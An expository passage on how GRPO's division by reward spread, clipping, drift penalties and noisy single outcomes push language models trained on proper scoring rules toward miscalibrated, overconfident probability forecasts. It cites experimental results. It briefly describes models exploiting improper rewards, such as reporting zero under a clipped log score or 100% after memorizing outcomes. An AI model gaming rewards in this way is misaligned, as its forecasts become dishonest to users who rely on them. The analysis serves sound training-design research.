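The spread of the rewards is 0.145 after a dry week and 0.292 after a flood, so dividing by it halves the influence of floods relative to dry weeks. As a result, the largest average push goes to a forecast of 5% instead of the honest 10%.

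The distortion is much larger when the responses nearly agree. If they all lie between 8% and 12%, their Brier scores differ by at most 0.008 after a dry week (−0.0064 against −0.0144) and by 0.072 after a flood (−0.7744 against −0.8464). The second range is nine times the first, so a flood gets a ninth of the weight of a dry week. By the formula for outcome weights, the best report is then

(0.10/9) / (0.10/9 + 0.90) = 0.012

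A forecaster that correctly believes the risk is 10% now has an incentive to report 1.2%.

Two papers derive this effect in general. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that for a yes-or-no question the division multiplies the "yes" part of the expected update by about 1/σ₁ and the "no" part by about 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the spreads of the rewards after each outcome. Ye and colleagues extend the result to any number of outcomes. If the evidence supports a probability qₖ for outcome k, the update pushes the model towards

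q̃ₖ = (qₖ / (σₖ + ε)) / Σ (qⱼ / (σⱼ + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Spreads of 9 and 1 and a true chance of 10% give 1.2% again.

Both derivations assume a large group, but the problem also occurs in small groups. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The response with the lower stated risk wins in nine weeks out of ten, and its heavy loss in the tenth week counts no more than one of its narrow wins.

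### Why the reports run to the extremes

The factor of nine arises with any smooth proper score, not only the Brier score. A small change in a report near c changes the reward in proportion to (1 − c) · m(c) if the event happens and c · m(c) if it does not, where m is the threshold weight. The ratio of the two spreads is therefore (1 − c)/c, whatever the threshold weights are. When the reports cluster around the true probability, the target's odds are the square of the true odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, and a 1% risk of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 99) becomes about 0.01%.

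The target also moves as the model's reports move toward it. If the reports fall to about 5% while the true chance stays at 10%, the target drops to 0.6%. The target is always below the current cluster of reports when the event's true chance is under 50%, and always above it when the chance is over 50%. At exactly 50%, training doesn't push the reports in either direction on average.

After the division, a response in a tight cluster earns its distance above the group's average report if the event happens and loses that distance if it does not. This creates the same incentive to report 0 or 1 as the linear score.

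The division also cancels any emphasis that the trainer has added. If the trainer multiplies the reward by ten after a flood, the spread after a flood grows tenfold as well, and the division removes the factor. Ye and colleagues prove this for any positive outcome weight, apart from the effect of ε. Threshold weights cancel too when the reports are close together, because m(c) multiplies both spreads. A trainer who compared several proper scores under the original GRPO might conclude that the choice barely matters, when the algorithm had erased most of the differences. (Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of five rewards by leaving out the division.)

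The same problem can arise when language models state confidence in their own answers. If every response in a group gives the same answer, all of them are right or all are wrong, so a bonus for correctness does not change the spread of their rewards. When the answers differ, the responses no longer share one outcome, and these derivations do not apply directly.

### Overconfidence that disappears without the division

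Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of "yes" at random between 0 and 1. They used a simple stand-in for a language model, which learned for each category how often to output each of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the log score.

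With standard GRPO, the model ended up reporting 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 50% and 0.99 for every category above it. Its average calibration error was 0.239, close to the roughly 0.24 expected from such reports if true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without GRPO's division by the group's spread, the error was 0.002. RLOO and PPO, which also don't divide by the spread, had errors of 0.002 and 0.005.

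Bereket and Leskovec then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of biology experiments. Each question asked how likely it was that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. They balanced the questions so that half the answers were yes, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Ranking (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Accuracy |
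|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here means how often the outcome the model thought more likely actually happened. It hardly changed, because the division pushes a forecast further from 50% but never across it. A developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

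The figure of 0.292 is higher than a careful developer would get. The GRPO model's reward on separate validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec continued to see where the forecasts would settle. A developer who stopped when that reward peaked would have a less overconfident model, but one trained on less data.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their Polymarket study. With standard GRPO, their model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Some markets are about near-certainties, so extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but the model's reasoning often didn't support them. In one response it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something".

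Removing the division made training less stable in that study. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. They expected a bounded reward like the Brier score to limit the instability. A trainer who only wants smaller updates can divide every reward by the same fixed number, which does not change the best report.

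### A distortion that need not be overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, on questions with two answers, but suspected that other strictly proper scores would behave the same way. Ye and colleagues tested both the Brier and the log score on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for its own evidence and often forecast questions with more than two outcomes.

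They trained the model four times, using both scores with and without the division, and kept the other settings the same. The training data were 1,028 Polymarket events, with 16 responses per group. The table shows the results on 3,188 forecasts of later events. The Brier score is the version whose minimum is −2, and an unusable forecast gets the worst possible score.

| Reward in training | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
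|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score was −0.731, so the model trained with the division scored worse than the untrained one. Unusable forecasts could explain about half of the gap in the Brier pair, but they explain none of the equally large gap in the log pair. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable from both models in a pair, the differences remained statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

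The damage grew during training, and most of it was in calibration. The models trained with the division were too confident. Ye and colleagues' confidence intervals account for chance differences between questions but not between training runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect, because it appeared under both scores and in a different model and task from those Bereket and Leskovec used.

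The formula does not always predict overconfidence. It guarantees a sharper forecast when the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, as is usual once a model's reports are near the truth. If the reports are on the wrong side of 50%, dividing by the spreads can flatten the target instead. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a flood but the model's reports still cluster around 70%. The spreads after a flood and after a dry week are then in the ratio 3 to 7, which makes the target 50%. The model moves in the right direction at first, but once its reports reach 30%, the target falls to about 16%.

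With three or more outcomes, the division can also change their relative odds. In the earlier river example, the chances are 90% for no flood, 8% for a severe flood and 2% for a catastrophic one. If the responses agree about the catastrophe and differ slightly in how they split the remaining 98%, the spreads under the Brier score are roughly in the ratio 1 to 10 to 4.6, in that order. The target becomes 98.7% for no flood, 0.9% for a severe flood and 0.5% for a catastrophic one. Both flood risks are then far too low, and a severe flood is forecast to be less than twice as likely as a catastrophic one, when it is actually four times as likely.

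These targets describe where training pushes the forecast at one moment, given a fixed set of evidence. In Ye and colleagues' training, the model may have found different articles for different responses in the same group, a case the proof does not cover. The weights also change whenever the model changes, so the model does not maximize a single distorted score throughout training.

### Subtracting the average is usually harmless

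The other half of the GRPO calculation, subtracting the group's average reward, doesn't change the incentive. Two papers, one by Bereket and Leskovec and one by Ye and colleagues, show that it multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses. With four responses, the update is three-quarters of its full size and points in the same direction.

This holds only if each response's reward depends on its own forecast and the outcome. Gao and colleagues study rewards that also depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for giving a different answer. Subtracting the average then favors responses that score above the others, even if they do so by lowering the others' rewards. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the mix of answers that people in various countries give to survey questions. With two responses per question,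 GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer. The model's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected version of the algorithm lowered it to 0.08.

A forecasting developer could make a similar mistake by scoring the average of a group's forecasts, which tends to be better than individual forecasts, and giving every response that same reward. Each reward would then equal the group's average reward, so subtracting that average would leave zero for every response and provide no training signal.

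### Clipping and drift penalties

Other parts of a training setup can also produce bad forecasts, and the remedy depends on whether they change the best report or only make it harder to learn.

"Clipping" refers to two different things here. One is a limit on the probabilities used in the score. Because the log score can reach minus infinity, trainers often set a floor, for example by counting any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Ye and colleagues point out that this makes the score improper. A forecaster that believes the risk of a flood is 0.05% can report 0 and get a slightly higher reward in dry weeks, while the floor limits its loss after a flood.

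The problem also affects beliefs above the floor. Reporting zero gives a higher expected reward than reporting honestly for any belief up to about 0.27%, so a forecaster would report zero for a catastrophe it believes has a one-in-500 chance. The trainer can avoid this by clipping the whole report to the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before scoring it. Reporting 0 then gives the same reward as reporting 0.1%, and an honest report maximizes expected reward for every belief within the range.

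The other kind of clipping limits how far one batch of responses can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec varied this limit in their simulation, down to a very strict one. Calibration error stayed at or below 0.005 without the division and at 0.239 with it, so this kind of clipping neither caused nor prevented the overconfidence.

Many trainers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model stays fixed as the reference, this penalty changes the best policy. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each response by exp(reward/β), where β is the size of the penalty. Suppose each response is just a number, with no written reasoning. The starting model's reports scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the honest forecast is 10%. With the Brier score, the trained reports would centre on 14% if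 β = 0.005 and on 11% if β = 0.001. The bias is towards the starting model's forecasts, so it could make the trained forecasts either too cautious or too extreme.

Turtel and colleagues began with β = 0.005 but kept resetting the reference to the current model. This penalty slows the model's changes without tying it to its starting point. Neither kind of penalty explains the overconfidence, since all four algorithms in the gene experiment had the same penalty of 0.001, and Ye and colleagues used none.

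### Learning from single outcomes

Even a sound incentive can be hard to learn from. If the true risk is 10%, reporting 10% beats reporting 5% by an average of 0.0025 per week under the Brier score. In any one week the difference is −0.0075 or +0.0925, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average advantage takes nearly 600 weeks to reach twice its standard error. More data solves this problem, but more training with the division makes the forecasts worse.

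Repeating questions during training is not a substitute for more data. Turtel and colleagues showed each question to the model only once because it memorized the outcomes on later passes. If a model has memorized that a flood occurred, it can earn the highest reward by reporting 100% without learning anything about how to forecast the next flood.

One way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with an estimate of its probability. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using prediction-market prices for events with few precedents and outcomes for events with many. For an event with a 10% chance, a price that is off by five percentage points is a much better estimate of the probability than one outcome, but the average of more than 36 similar outcomes is typically better still. A model trained only on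 prices would also struggle to beat the market. A developer's LessWrong post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, describes training on prices as more stable but limited and biased, and reports a switch to real outcomes.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to forecast which team will win an American football game in progress. When they rewarded each forecast according to the final result, training damaged calibration. They instead scored forecasts against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. If that share is 60%, the model gets the highest reward by reporting 60%, whoever wins this particular game. With this reward alone, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model with no special training.

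A simple table of past results and the leading model also reached the same Brier score, so the experiment is better evidence about training than about forecasting skill. The market still scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others lacked.

Historical frequencies can also distort incentives. Suppose teams in a certain situation win 60% of the time, but 70% with a healthy quarterback and 50% without one. If the reward uses the overall 60%, a model that notices the healthy quarterback and honestly reports 70% gets a lower reward than one that ignores the player. Dividing the past games more finely avoids this but leaves fewer games in each group, and Xu et al. caution that noise remains when the estimate comes from a limited number of similar cases. Wars and dam failures lack the thousands of comparable situations available in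 football.

Training on single outcomes can work. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on real outcomes with a proper score, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Football may be an especially hard case because every play in a game shares the same final result, so many forecasts can cover only a few independent outcomes.

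Singh and colleagues found a second problem, in the reasoning that the model writes before its forecast. Reinforcement learning normally makes every word of a well-rewarded response more likely, even when the response contains a bad argument and its forecast scored well by luck. In their runs, this made the reasoning incoherent. One remedy they tried was to have the model state a probability with no reasoning, and this was the version that matched the market's calibration. The other was a mask that lets the reward adjust only the final forecast. The masked model's forecast still followed from its written reasoning, which matters to a user who wants to check why the probability is high before acting on it.
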